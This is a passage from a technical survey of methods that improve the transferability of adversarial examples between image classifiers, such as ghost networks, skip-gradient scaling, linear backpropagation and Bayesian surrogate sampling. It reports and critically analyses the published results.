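Li and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50s independently to see whether ghost networks could replace them. An ordinary ensemble of the three fooled the nine test models with 46.8% of its examples on average. Thirty ghost networks made from one of them, used three per step, reached 52.5% with the same computation per step. Thirty ghost networks made from all three reached 54.3%, so the two extra training runs added less than two points. One of the surrogates was among the test models, which raises all three averages.

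The ghost networks' predicted probabilities differed from each other at least as much as those of the independently trained ResNet-50s. But random noise also makes predictions differ, so this doesn't show that the ghost networks have different weaknesses. The transfer rates are better evidence that their variety is useful.

Ghost networks also helped ensembles of different architectures. When Li and colleagues used five of the six ordinary networks as surrogates and tested on the sixth, ghost networks raised the momentum attack's success rate by 7 to 13 points. On Inception-v3, it rose from 72.2% to 82.1%. With all six as surrogates, the success rate on the adversarially trained networks rose by 5 to 10 points.

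They then reproduced the attack that won the NeurIPS 2017 competition, the momentum attack of Dong and colleagues on an ensemble of eight networks. Adding ghost networks raised its average success rate against the competition's top three defences from 33.6% to 39.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from the two weaker defences. Against the strongest, the rate rose only from 13.6% to 14.8%.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a budget of 16/255, examples made with ghost networks fooled VGG-16 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the plain momentum attack on ResNet-50. The average success rate over 13 models, including the surrogate, rose from 38.3% to 43.9%. That average includes the Swin transformer, where the rate fell from 28.1% to 9.9%. The rate rose on the other three transformers, so the Swin figure may be an error.

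Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ensembles such as ghost networks tend to do worse than other ensembles because their members are too similar. The comparison isn't quite fair, since most of the other attacks used four separately trained networks and the ghost results appear to come from a single ResNet-50. But LGV, which gets its variants through extra training, reached 58.8%, apparently also from one base network.

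### When the erosion is too strong

Accuracy falls as Λ grows, until the variants no longer resemble a working classifier. Li and colleagues chose Λ based on accuracy, so their values aren't necessarily the best for transfer. Later researchers varied the strength and measured attack success directly.

In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) set random weights to zero at each step of a targeted attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they tried zeroing weights with probabilities from 1% to 9%. The average success rate peaked at 72.4% with a probability of 5%, and the mean over the whole range was 66.3%. They also tried removing the most important weights, but this quickly ruined the surrogate.

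Nearly all of the effect came from the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the signal. Masking only these layers gave 72.1%. Setting a channel's scale to zero replaces its content with a constant, so the method is largely dropout on whole channels. This kind of dropout therefore works on residual networks too, and the split between methods in the original experiments was not a strict rule.

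Transformers appear to tolerate much heavier dropout. A transformer block has an attention part, which exchanges information between patches of the image, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages several random dropout versions of the feed-forward part. Dropping 30% of the units worked best, while dropping 50% reduced the transfer rate. Heavier dropout also required averaging more versions to compensate.

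When they instead set random attention scores to zero, the attack still reliably fooled the surrogate with up to 40% of the scores removed. As they removed more scores, success on other models rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each target. An attacker who can't test the target therefore can't know the best setting exactly.

The 30% dropout rate is not directly comparable with the 0.6% for Inception-v3, because the dropout affects only one part of each block and the skip connections carry the rest of the signal past it. Liu and colleagues (2025) also point out that transformers are often trained with dropout, which leaves them with redundant units.

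### Self-ensembles in vision transformers

A vision transformer offers another way to get several classifiers from one network, without any randomness. Besides the patches, many of these models process an extra vector called the class token, which gathers information from the patches in block after block. After the last block, a final layer, the classification head, turns this token into a label. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, presented at ICLR 2022, apply the same head to the class token after every block. If the blocks are $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and the head is g, classifier k computes

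$$F_k(x) = g(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))).$$

The attack then tries to fool all n classifiers together. In the DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues tested, the first six classifiers initially had almost no accuracy, because the head had been trained only on the class token from the last block. They therefore added a small module after each block that adjusts the class token and combines it with information from the patches. They trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on one graphics processor.

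The table shows how often momentum-attack examples with a budget of 16/255 fooled ResNet-152, in percent.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Last classifier only | Self-ensemble | With trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 million | 45.6 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 45.1 | 49.5 | 61.7 |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |

Larger surrogates produced more transferable examples with the full method, but with the ordinary attack, a surrogate 17 times larger was no better. The extra training matters a great deal, and without it the self-ensemble gave no benefit on the smallest model.

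*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) objects that many transformers don't have enough class tokens for this method and that the training step requires access to ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues propose averaging the patches when a model has no class token.

More recent attacks on transformers return to random changes. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from four transformers and makes three variants of each by dropping attention heads, randomly scaling attention scores or mixing features in the feed-forward part. An automatic search sets the strength of each change by testing how well a variant's examples transfer to the other three transformers. This raised the average success rate on convolutional networks, such as ResNets and Inceptions, from 48.1% to 78.8%.

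However, the original ensemble was a weak baseline. After ten steps it failed to fool two of its own four surrogates more than 20% of the time, so it had not yet overfitted to them. Tripling the step size, without any variants, raised the rate on convolutional networks to 65.5%. The variants also required six times as much computation during the attack, plus the one-off search.

Liu and colleagues (2025) combine their dropout method with several other changes and learn during the attack which to apply in each block. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the average attack success rate over eight models, including the surrogate, rose from 54.1% to 86.9%. Dropout probably accounts for only part of this gain, because another component, a set of extra tokens trained to make the surrogate more robust, reached almost 70% alone.

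### In what sense averaging smooths the loss

Averaging over variants lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones. Suppose erosion shifts the peak from the earlier one-dimensional example, 3 − (k/2)d², at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average loss at the original top is then 3 − (k/2) × 0.09, which is 2.91 for a wide peak with k = 2 and 2.1 for a narrow one with k = 20. An attack on the average loss will therefore tend to end up at the wide peak. But averaging doesn't widen either peak in this example, and the trained network's weights stay the same.

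A Taylor expansion gives a more general result. For light dropout on a single layer with signals $h_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \frac{\Lambda}{2(1-\Lambda)}\sum_i h_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i^2}.$$

*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) uses an expansion of this kind to explain why dropout during training favours flatness with respect to the hidden layers. Training minimises the loss, so the added term penalises upward curvature. An untargeted attack maximises the loss, so the same term penalises sharp peaks but rewards upward curvature, and dropout does not favour flatness in general. Su and colleagues derive a similar term for randomly removing weights. Their attack is targeted and lowers the loss for the chosen label, so the term penalises upward curvature, as it does in training.

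*Dropout in training neural networks* (Zhang, Zhou and Xu, 2021) found that training with dropout leads to flatter minima in weight space, and *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) reports the same for a ResNet-20 and a transformer. These results don't apply to ghost networks, which add dropout only after training.

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of their ghost networks and how much the networks disagreed, but not flatness in either weight space or input space. Su and colleagues measured something closer to flatness. They estimated how much the attack depends on each weight by multiplying the second derivative of the loss by the square of the weight. They then computed the Gini coefficient of these estimates, which is 0 when all weights matter equally and near 1 when a few dominate. It was 0.08 for their method and between 0.12 and 0.33 for seven others. However, the coefficient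 doesn't measure flatness, because halving every second derivative would leave it unchanged.

It does fit another of their results. When they deleted the most important 0.5% of the surrogate's weights, the other attacks' success rates on that surrogate fell from about 98% to between 16% and 51%, while their own attack's fell to 64.5%. Spreading the attack over more weights could improve transfer whether or not the loss is flat.

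*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains ghost networks by arguing that both kinds of erosion produce noise with weaker interactions, meaning that the noise depends less on particular combinations of pixels. This explanation doesn't involve flatness either.

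## Favouring gradients through skip connections

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) alters only the gradient that the attack follows and leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged. Ghost networks, by contrast, disturb the signals inside the surrogate, so every variant makes slightly different predictions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed SGM in *Skip Connections Matter* after an experiment on ResNet-18. They crafted adversarial examples with the basic iterative method and blocked parts of the gradient in the last three residual blocks. When the gradient bypassed the last two residual modules and used only their skip connections, the transfer rate to VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%, even though this discarded part of the correct gradient.

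### From blocks to paths

A residual block computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$, where $f_{i+1}$ is the residual module, so its slope is $1 + f'_{i+1}$. For a network with L blocks, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as a product:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_L}\left[\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + f'_{i+1}\right)\right]\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

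Multiplying out the brackets produces one term for every way of choosing the 1 or the f′ from each block. Each term corresponds to a path through the network, so L blocks give $2^L$ paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

SGM multiplies the slope of every residual module by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

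$$\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma f'_{i+1}\right).$$

A path through k modules gains a factor of γ from each one, so its weight becomes $\gamma^k$. The path that uses only skip connections keeps a weight of 1.

If the modules in three blocks have slopes of 0.8, −0.5 and 2.0, the true gradient through the blocks is 1.8 × 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.7. Scaling the slopes by γ = 0.5 changes it to 1.4 × 0.75 × 2.0 = 2.1. The table splits both products into their eight paths. Because some contributions are negative, each path's share is its absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all eight.

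| Modules on the path | True contribution | With γ = 0.5 | True share | Share with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.3% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 24.7% | 28.6% |
| 1 and 2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| 2 and 3 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 9.9% | 2.9% |
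| Sum | 2.7 | 2.1 | 100% | 100% |

The skip-only path more than doubles its share, while the path through all three modules loses most of its share. The share of paths through a single module also rises slightly, even though SGM halves them, because the longer paths shrink more.

Both sums are positive here, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same step either way. In a real network, each slope is a matrix and the balance between paths differs from pixel to pixel, so reweighting the paths reverses the sign for some pixels. For example, a single module with a slope of −1.5 has a true factor of −0.5, but γ = 0.5 changes it to +0.25.

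The effect is much stronger in a deep network. If every module in a 16-block network had a slope of 1, the average path, weighted by its contribution to the gradient, would cross eight modules without SGM and fewer than three with γ = 0.2. Relatively short paths already dominate the gradients of real residual networks, as *On residual network depth* (2025) notes in its account of earlier work. SGM strengthens this tendency, whereas the random factors of skip-connection erosion favour neither the skip connections nor the modules on average.

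### Scaling the gradient at the ReLUs

The attacker only needs to multiply the gradient by γ each time it passes backwards through a residual module, which requires no list of paths and no extra forward or backward passes. The official implementation of *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), in csdongxian's code repository, scales the gradient at the ReLUs, because the skip connections have none. If a module contains two ReLUs, each must multiply the gradient by the square root of γ so that the whole module scales it by γ. Many ResNets have another ReLU after the skip connection and the module meet. Scaling the gradient there shrinks both routes equally and doesn't change the gradient's sign.

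The code doesn't adjust gradients in downsampling blocks. These blocks change the dimensions of the signal, so the network can't add the input directly to the module's output, and a convolutional layer replaces the skip connection. The block's slope is then the sum of two learned terms instead of 1 + f′, and the attack has no unaltered copy of the input to favour. Four of the 16 blocks in a standard ResNet-50 are of this kind.

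DenseNets, which pass each layer's output to all later layers in the same dense block, need no such exception, and the code scales the gradient in every dense block. The repository's example commands swap the γ values meant for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, so it is worth checking them before use.

### Transfer rates from ResNets and DenseNets

Wu and colleagues used eight surrogates (five ResNets and three DenseNets) and ten targets, three of which were adversarially trained. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that all the surrogates classified correctly, allowing perturbations of up to 16/255 and using ten steps of 2/255 against the ordinary targets. The table gives transfer rates in percent for the best surrogate of each family. SGM here means PGD with the altered gradient and no momentum.

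| Target | ResNet-152: PGD | Momentum | SGM | DenseNet-201: PGD | Momentum | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.0 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 57.6 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| SENet-154 | 29.4 | 53.1 | 61.8 | 39.8 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 26.6 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 36.0 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 21.0 | 43.3 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.1 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 50.1 | 55.0 |

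SGM raises PGD's success rate by 25 to 35 percentage points and beats the momentum attack by 4 to 14. The surrogates had to classify the original images correctly, but the targets did not, so some of the targets' ordinary mistakes probably count as successes. This affects all three attacks alike.

SGM's lead over momentum is more impressive because its perturbation is much smaller. The root-mean-square change was 6.3 pixel steps for PGD, 7.7 for SGM and 12.6 for momentum. Momentum's larger perturbation might explain part of its success, but it can't explain SGM's lead.

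Adding SGM to the momentum attack on DenseNet-201 raised its transfer rates by another 12 to 22 points, to 87.1% on VGG-19 and 81.5% on Inception-v3.

Adversarially trained targets were harder to fool. Examples made on ResNet-152 with SGM succeeded 20% to 32% of the time, compared with 16% to 24% for momentum. A translation-invariant attack, which in effect averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, succeeded 38% to 46% of the time without SGM and 44% to 53% with it.

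Wu and colleagues also concluded that networks with more skip connections make better surrogates. With γ = 0.5 and Inception-v3 as the target, SGM raised the transfer rate from 23.2% to 28.9% on ResNet-18, from 26.6% to 44.8% on ResNet-152 and from 36.0% to 65.5% on DenseNet-201, which has about 30 times as many skip connections as ResNet-152. But DenseNet-201 was already the best surrogate under plain PGD, and the networks differ in many other ways. ResNet-34 reached 43.4% and ResNet-101 only 38.4%, although ResNet-101 has about twice as many blocks. Wu and colleagues suggested that differences in block design may explain such exceptions. They compared ResNets only with others built from the same kind of block, but ranked the DenseNets above all the ResNets. LGV's results later cast doubt on how much skip connections matter for transfer.

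### Choosing gamma

For the iterative attack, the best γ was 0.2 on ResNets and 0.5 on DenseNets. For the single-step attack, Wu and colleagues chose weaker decay, with γ set to 0.5 on ResNets and 0.7 on DenseNets. On DenseNets, transfer worsened when γ fell below about 0.5. They argue that the decay directs the attack towards low-level features, such as edges and textures, which networks tend to share, but that an attack that ignores the higher layers loses necessary information about the class.

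The best γ depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target. An attacker can therefore tune γ without access to the target, for instance by crafting adversarial examples on DenseNet-201 and testing them on VGG-19. This gives 0.5, which was also the best value against SENet-154. Randomly removing attention scores in a transformer lacks this practical advantage, because the best setting varied from target to target.

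### Transformers and networks without skip connections

Three of the original authors and three others later extended the method to more architectures. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, start with transformers, whose blocks contain an attention part A and a feed-forward part M, each with its own skip connection. Scaling both gives

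$$(1 + \gamma M')(1 + \gamma A') = 1 + \gamma A' + \gamma M' + \gamma^2 M'A'.$$

A transformer block behaves like two residual blocks in a row. In a preliminary test on ViT-B, blocking the gradient through attention improved transfer more than blocking it through the feed-forward part. The team suspects that attention learns features specific to one model.

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks sends the signal along parallel branches of different lengths. In the block that Wang, Mo and colleagues use as an example, two branches have one convolutional layer each, one has two and one has three. They multiply the gradient by γ at each convolutional layer, which gives the branches weights of γ, γ, γ² and γ³. Dividing out the common factor of γ, which doesn't affect the gradient's sign, leaves relative weights of 1, 1, γ and γ². The method therefore favours short paths,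 and a skip connection is the shortest path possible.

The tests of the extension used a budget of 16/255, ten steps and γ = 0.6 for every surrogate. The table shows transfer rates in percent for PGD. ConViT-B is a transformer.

| Target | ResNet-50: PGD | With SGM | ViT-B: PGD | With SGM | Inception-v3: PGD | With SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
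| DenseNet-201 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| SENet-154 | 17.8 | 37.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 44.9 |
| ConViT-B | 2.8 | 7.9 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

SGM helps in every case, but much less when the surrogate is a transformer. With ViT-B, the gains were between one and seven points across all ten targets. SGM also does little to help attacks transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Even with SGM, over 90% of the examples from ResNet-50 failed against ConViT-B. The table uses a single value of γ as a compromise between surrogates. ResNet-50 did best at about 0.2 and Inception-v3 at about 0.6, and ViT-B also did better with stronger decay than the shared value gives, so the table probably understates how much SGM can help on ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

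The method also worked for targeted attacks. An attack that maximises the chosen label's logit, run for 300 steps on ResNet-50, succeeded against VGG-16 63.5% of the time with SGM and 37.9% without it. SGM raised PGD's success rate by only half a percentage point to about two points against three adversarially trained defences, but from 11.8% to 29.5% against a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it.

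### Linear backpropagation

In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) also altered the backward pass, but for a different reason. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly, which suggests that a more linear surrogate should work better. Guo, Li and Chen tested this by removing the ReLUs from the last two groups of layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. With a budget of about 8/255, the iterative attack's transfer rate to a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, even though the surrogate classified less accurately. Retraining the altered network for the best number of epochs raised the rate to 91.4%.

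They then kept the original network for the forward pass and ignored the ReLUs only when computing the gradient. This method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), reached 91.6% without retraining.

A ReLU normally blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. In the simplified residual block, the usual slope is $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$, where $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. LinBP drops $M_i$. On its own this would let more gradient through the module, shifting the balance away from the skip connection, which is the opposite of what SGM does. Guo and colleagues therefore rescale the module's term:

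$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\lVert W_i M_i W_{i+1}\rVert_2}{\lVert W_i W_{i+1}\rVert_2}.$$

The module's gradient keeps its original size but gets a new direction, whereas SGM only rescales it. It is therefore easy to combine the two by multiplying $\alpha_i$ by γ.

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues altered the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 and ran 300 steps. The table gives the average transfer rate, in percent, over five other networks. They tried nine values of γ for SGM alone and reported the best. For the combination they tried two values, and the table shows the result for γ = 0.5.

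| Attack | Budget 0.03 (about 8/255) | 0.05 (about 13/255) | 0.1 (about 26/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.2 | 38.6 | 63.1 |
| I-FGSM with SGM | 32.0 | 52.1 | 81.4 |
| I-FGSM with LinBP | 46.2 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| I-FGSM with both | 52.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 |

LinBP gains more than twice as much as SGM at the two smaller budgets. It also works without skip connections, averaging 71.1% at a budget of 0.05 with Inception-v3, which has none, as the surrogate. Adding SGM to LinBP gains only one to six more points, so the two methods seem to correct much the same problem, although there was little room left for improvement at the largest budget.

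*Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability* (2023) also reports that blocked gradients harm transfer, but finds that setting every ReLU's slope to 1 is not the best remedy. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope with one based on SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so that the slope still depends on the unit's input but changes gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. It also modifies the gradient of max-pooling layers.

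### Whether SGM flattens anything

Taken literally, the claim that SGM flattens the surrogate is false, because SGM changes neither the surrogate's weights nor its forward pass. At any given image, the loss, its true gradient and its Hessian are unchanged, so every measure of sharpness is also unchanged, in both weight space and input space.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that SGM gives the attack a steadier gradient, as a smoother surrogate would. Suppose that a small change to the image shifts a module's slope from 2 to −1.5. The block's true factor then jumps from 3 to −0.5, which reverses the direction of the next step. With γ = 0.5 the factor goes from 2 to 0.25, and the direction stays the same. With one block and a linear loss on top of it, the SGM gradient is the true gradient of a network that computes x + γf(x), whose curvatures are all γ times the original ones. With more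 blocks or a curved loss, this equivalence no longer holds, because SGM still evaluates the slopes on signals from the unaltered forward pass, and in general no loss function has the SGM gradient as its gradient.

Two results from Wu and colleagues fit this account. In single-step attacks on the surrogate itself, SGM succeeded more often than the true gradient for nearly all budgets above 2/255, and at 16/255 it raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 71.5% to 76.9%. The true gradient gives the best direction only for a very small step, while the SGM gradient apparently describes the loss better over a longer distance, much as an average over nearby points would. SGM's perturbations were also about a fifth larger than PGD's, which fits because steadier movement uses more of the budget.

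LinBP also supports this idea. The retrained VGG-19, which had no ReLUs in its last two groups of layers, was a more linear network with a different loss surface. Yet with the iterative attack, its transfer rates to three other networks were all within 0.6 points of those of the original network with a linearised gradient, so changing the gradient was enough for transfer.

"Skip Connections Matter", which introduced SGM, offers a different explanation and suggests that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share. Wang, Mo and colleagues add a visual comparison of only four photographs, in which smaller values of γ spread the important regions over more of the picture. They also prove that, for a network with a single residual block and two inputs, some γ below 1 makes the attack point more directly away from the distribution of the training data. The proof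 makes restrictive assumptions about the block's derivatives and finds a suitable γ by letting γ approach zero, where the real attacks work poorly.

Low-level features and a steadier gradient may both contribute, but transfer rates alone can't distinguish their effects. A more direct test would compare the curvature of the surrogate's loss at the final images from PGD and SGM. Wu and colleagues report no such measurement, so it is unclear whether SGM leads the attack to flatter regions of the unchanged loss or to equally sharp regions that more networks share.

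## Sampling surrogate weights from a Bayesian posterior

Training the same network twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights, because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data still doesn't know its weights, but can estimate a probability distribution over them. Bayesian attacks sample their surrogates from that distribution. Ghost networks are also random surrogates, made by randomly changing one network, but those changes are not meant to resemble the results of training.

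### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Let D be the training data. Bayes' rule combines a prior p(w), which expresses what weights are plausible before training, with the probability that weights w give to the training labels:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The result is the posterior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, finding the single most probable w is the same as ordinary training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A Bayesian prediction instead averages over the whole posterior, in practice over S samples from it:

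$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

The attacker looks for the change to the image, within the budget, that minimizes this averaged probability of the true label.

Suppose we sample ten networks. One change to the input exploits a quirk of the first network, lowering the true label's probability to 1% there but leaving it at 90% on the other nine. A second change lowers it to 40% on all ten. An attack on the first network alone selects the first change, while an attack that minimizes the average probability across all ten selects the second, because its average is 40% rather than 81.1%.

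In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020, published at UAI in 2022), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues argue that the target model is itself approximately a random draw from the posterior. They cite experiments in which the functions that ordinary training tends to find also have high posterior probability, but acknowledge that this is not proof.

If they are right, we can't expect sampling to beat a deep ensemble (a set of networks trained independently from different starting weights), because the ensemble's networks come from the same process as the target. Gubri and colleagues accept this, and consider a deep ensemble the best surrogate for a known architecture when computation is unlimited. They intend sampling as an approximation that needs less computation.

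### Cyclical Langevin sampling

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics turns training into sampling by adding noise to each update:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla \tilde U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\alpha_k}\,\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Here $\tilde U$ is an estimate of −log p(D | w) − log p(w) from a small batch of images, and $\alpha_k$ is the step size. Without the noise term, the update is ordinary gradient descent and the weights settle near a minimum. The noise keeps them moving so that, for small steps, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

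Posterior sampling gives some reason to expect surrogates from flat regions of weight space. Near a minimum where U has curvature k in some direction, the samples have a variance of about 1/k in that direction, so their standard deviation is about 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.22 for k = 20. If two one-dimensional valleys have these curvatures and are equally deep, the flatter one holds √10, or about 3.2, times as much posterior probability. But a short training run may not sample valleys in those proportions, and Gubri and colleagues report no measurements of sharpness.

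They use a cyclical version of the method (cSGLD). On ImageNet, each cycle lasts 45 epochs, or passes through the training data. The learning rate starts each cycle at 0.1, high enough to carry the network away from its current minimum, and then falls along a cosine curve. The algorithm adds noise only in the last three epochs of a cycle and saves the network after each of them, so five cycles take 225 epochs and produce 15 ResNet-50s. Adding the noise increases the computation in an epoch by about 0.015%.

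The attack uses the same loop as for ghost networks, with a different network at each step, but takes the networks from a saved list. It shuffles the list and cycles through it, so with 15 networks and 50 steps, each network supplies three or four gradients. If there are samples from several architectures, each step takes one network from each architecture and averages their gradients.

### Results on three datasets

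The table gives transfer rates in percent for I-FGSM when the surrogates and the target share an architecture. The total number of training epochs is in brackets. The perturbation budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and a tenth of the pixel range on MNIST.

| Surrogates | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | MNIST, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 57.8 (130) | 77.6 (300) | 34.5 (50) |
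| 2 independent networks | 74.3 (260) | 84.8 (600) | 36.4 (100) |
| 5 independent networks | 92.8 (650) | 94.8 (1,500) | 43.1 (250) |
| 15 independent networks | 98.3 (1,950) | 97.8 (4,500) | 45.2 (750) |
| cSGLD samples | 90.8 (225) | 92.7 (300) | 41.5 (50) |

After a fifth to a third of the training, the samples come within about two points of five independent networks. Fifteen independent networks do better on all three datasets, as the theory predicts.

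Sampling also helps when the target has a different architecture. With ResNet-50 surrogates and 135 epochs of training, 23.4% of the examples crafted on a single network fooled DenseNet-121. Ghost networks raised this to 32.6% and SGM to 39.1%, while cSGLD reached 61.5%. On EfficientNet-B0, cSGLD (31.1%) barely beat SGM (30.7%), but combining them raised the rate to 52.2%. But the benefit depends on the surrogate's architecture. When both surrogate and target were MNASNets, small networks designed for phones, cSGLD did worse than a single network (25.3% against 29.2%).

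### What the two headline figures compare

Gubri and colleagues report that cSGLD raises the transfer success rate by up to 83.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on MNIST, with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial images. Examples crafted on networks with two hidden layers, sampled with cSGLD, fooled a network with one hidden layer 98.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for examples crafted on a single ordinary network with two hidden layers.

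But about 91% of the ordinary network's gradients on the test images were shorter than 10⁻⁸, the numerical tolerance of the attack software, compared with 11% for cSGLD. Gradients shrink with the probability left for the wrong classes, so a very confident network produces tiny ones. With a per-pixel limit, the attack uses only the gradient's signs, and the gap for the same two networks falls to 20 points (60.1% against 40.2%). Momentum, which rescales the gradient, raised the ordinary network's rate from 17.2% to 80.7% when surrogate and target both had two hidden layers. Most of the 83.2-point gap is therefore probably due to the baseline attack failing for numerical reasons. On ImageNet, only about 0.1% of gradients vanished with either method, so this problem doesn't affect those comparisons.

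The abstract's other headline claim is that cSGLD reaches a 94% success rate with 2.4 exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) of training compute, compared with 11.6 for a deep ensemble. The 94% matches the result for the straight-line attack on ResNet-50. In the detailed results for that attack, five independent networks reached 94.5% after 650 epochs, which is about 6.8 exaflops at the same compute per epoch. An ensemble using 11.6 exaflops would contain eight or nine networks.

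The paper's introduction gives figures of 2.36 and 5.92 exaflops, which do agree with the detailed results for the per-pixel attack. For iterative attacks on ImageNet, the method therefore reduces computation by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9, rather than almost 5.

### How much the posterior matters

If closeness to the posterior explained transfer, a more accurate sampler should produce better surrogates. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the standard of accuracy for Bayesian networks but is too slow for large ones, so Gubri and colleagues tried it on MNIST with the single-hidden-layer network. Under the per-pixel limit, adversarial examples made with its samples fooled a target of the same architecture only 1.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for one ordinary network and 61.8% for cSGLD. The sampler may have been badly tuned, since Gubri and colleagues took the training settings from another team's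 study and don't report the accuracy of the sampled networks. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that approximating the posterior better improves transfer.

On ImageNet, they also tested snapshot ensembles, which use a cyclical learning rate like cSGLD's but add no noise and save one network per cycle. They count these among the competitive methods, along with cSGLD and deep ensembles. Visiting several minima may therefore matter more than the noise that makes the procedure Bayesian. On CIFAR-10, variety both between minima and around each one helped. The success rate rose from 76.6% to 81.6% when the second cycle began and to 87.2% by the end of that cycle.

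### A fine-tuning objective from a Gaussian posterior

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from one pretrained network instead. It assumes that the posterior is an isotropic Gaussian, $\mathcal N(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$, which spreads equally in every direction around the weights $\hat w$. The attack can then draw new weights at every step, so the number of surrogates is unlimited.

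This needs no training, but random changes to the weights can damage the network. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune $\hat w$ so that the networks around it also classify well. With L(w) as the average training loss, the natural objective is

$$\min_{\hat w}\; \mathbb E_{\Delta w \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\hat w + \Delta w).$$

Estimating this average would take many sampled networks for every update. They replace it with the worst case among the more probable changes. The density of an isotropic Gaussian depends only on the length of Δw, so these changes form a ball of some radius λ:

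$$\min_{\hat w}\; \max_{\lVert \Delta w \rVert_2 \le \lambda} L(\hat w + \Delta w).$$

Here the objective begins to favour flatness in weight space because it penalises any nearby weights with a high loss. The objective of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has the same form.

Finding the exact worst case is too expensive, so they approximate the loss inside the ball as linear. With g = ∇L($\hat w$), the worst change is then a step of length λ straight up the slope:

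$$\Delta w^* = \lambda\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

Differentiating the linear approximation at this step gives g + HΔw\*, where H is the Hessian in weight space. For 25 million weights, H would have more than 600 trillion entries, but the update needs only its product with one vector. That product is approximately the change in the gradient over a short step in the same direction:

$$H\Delta w^* \approx \frac{\nabla L(\hat w + \gamma \Delta w^*) - \nabla L(\hat w)}{\gamma}.$$

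On ImageNet, λ = 1 and γ = 0.1, so the update direction is ten times the gradient at the shifted weights minus nine times the gradient at $\hat w$. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations instead of one. Fine-tuning takes ten epochs.

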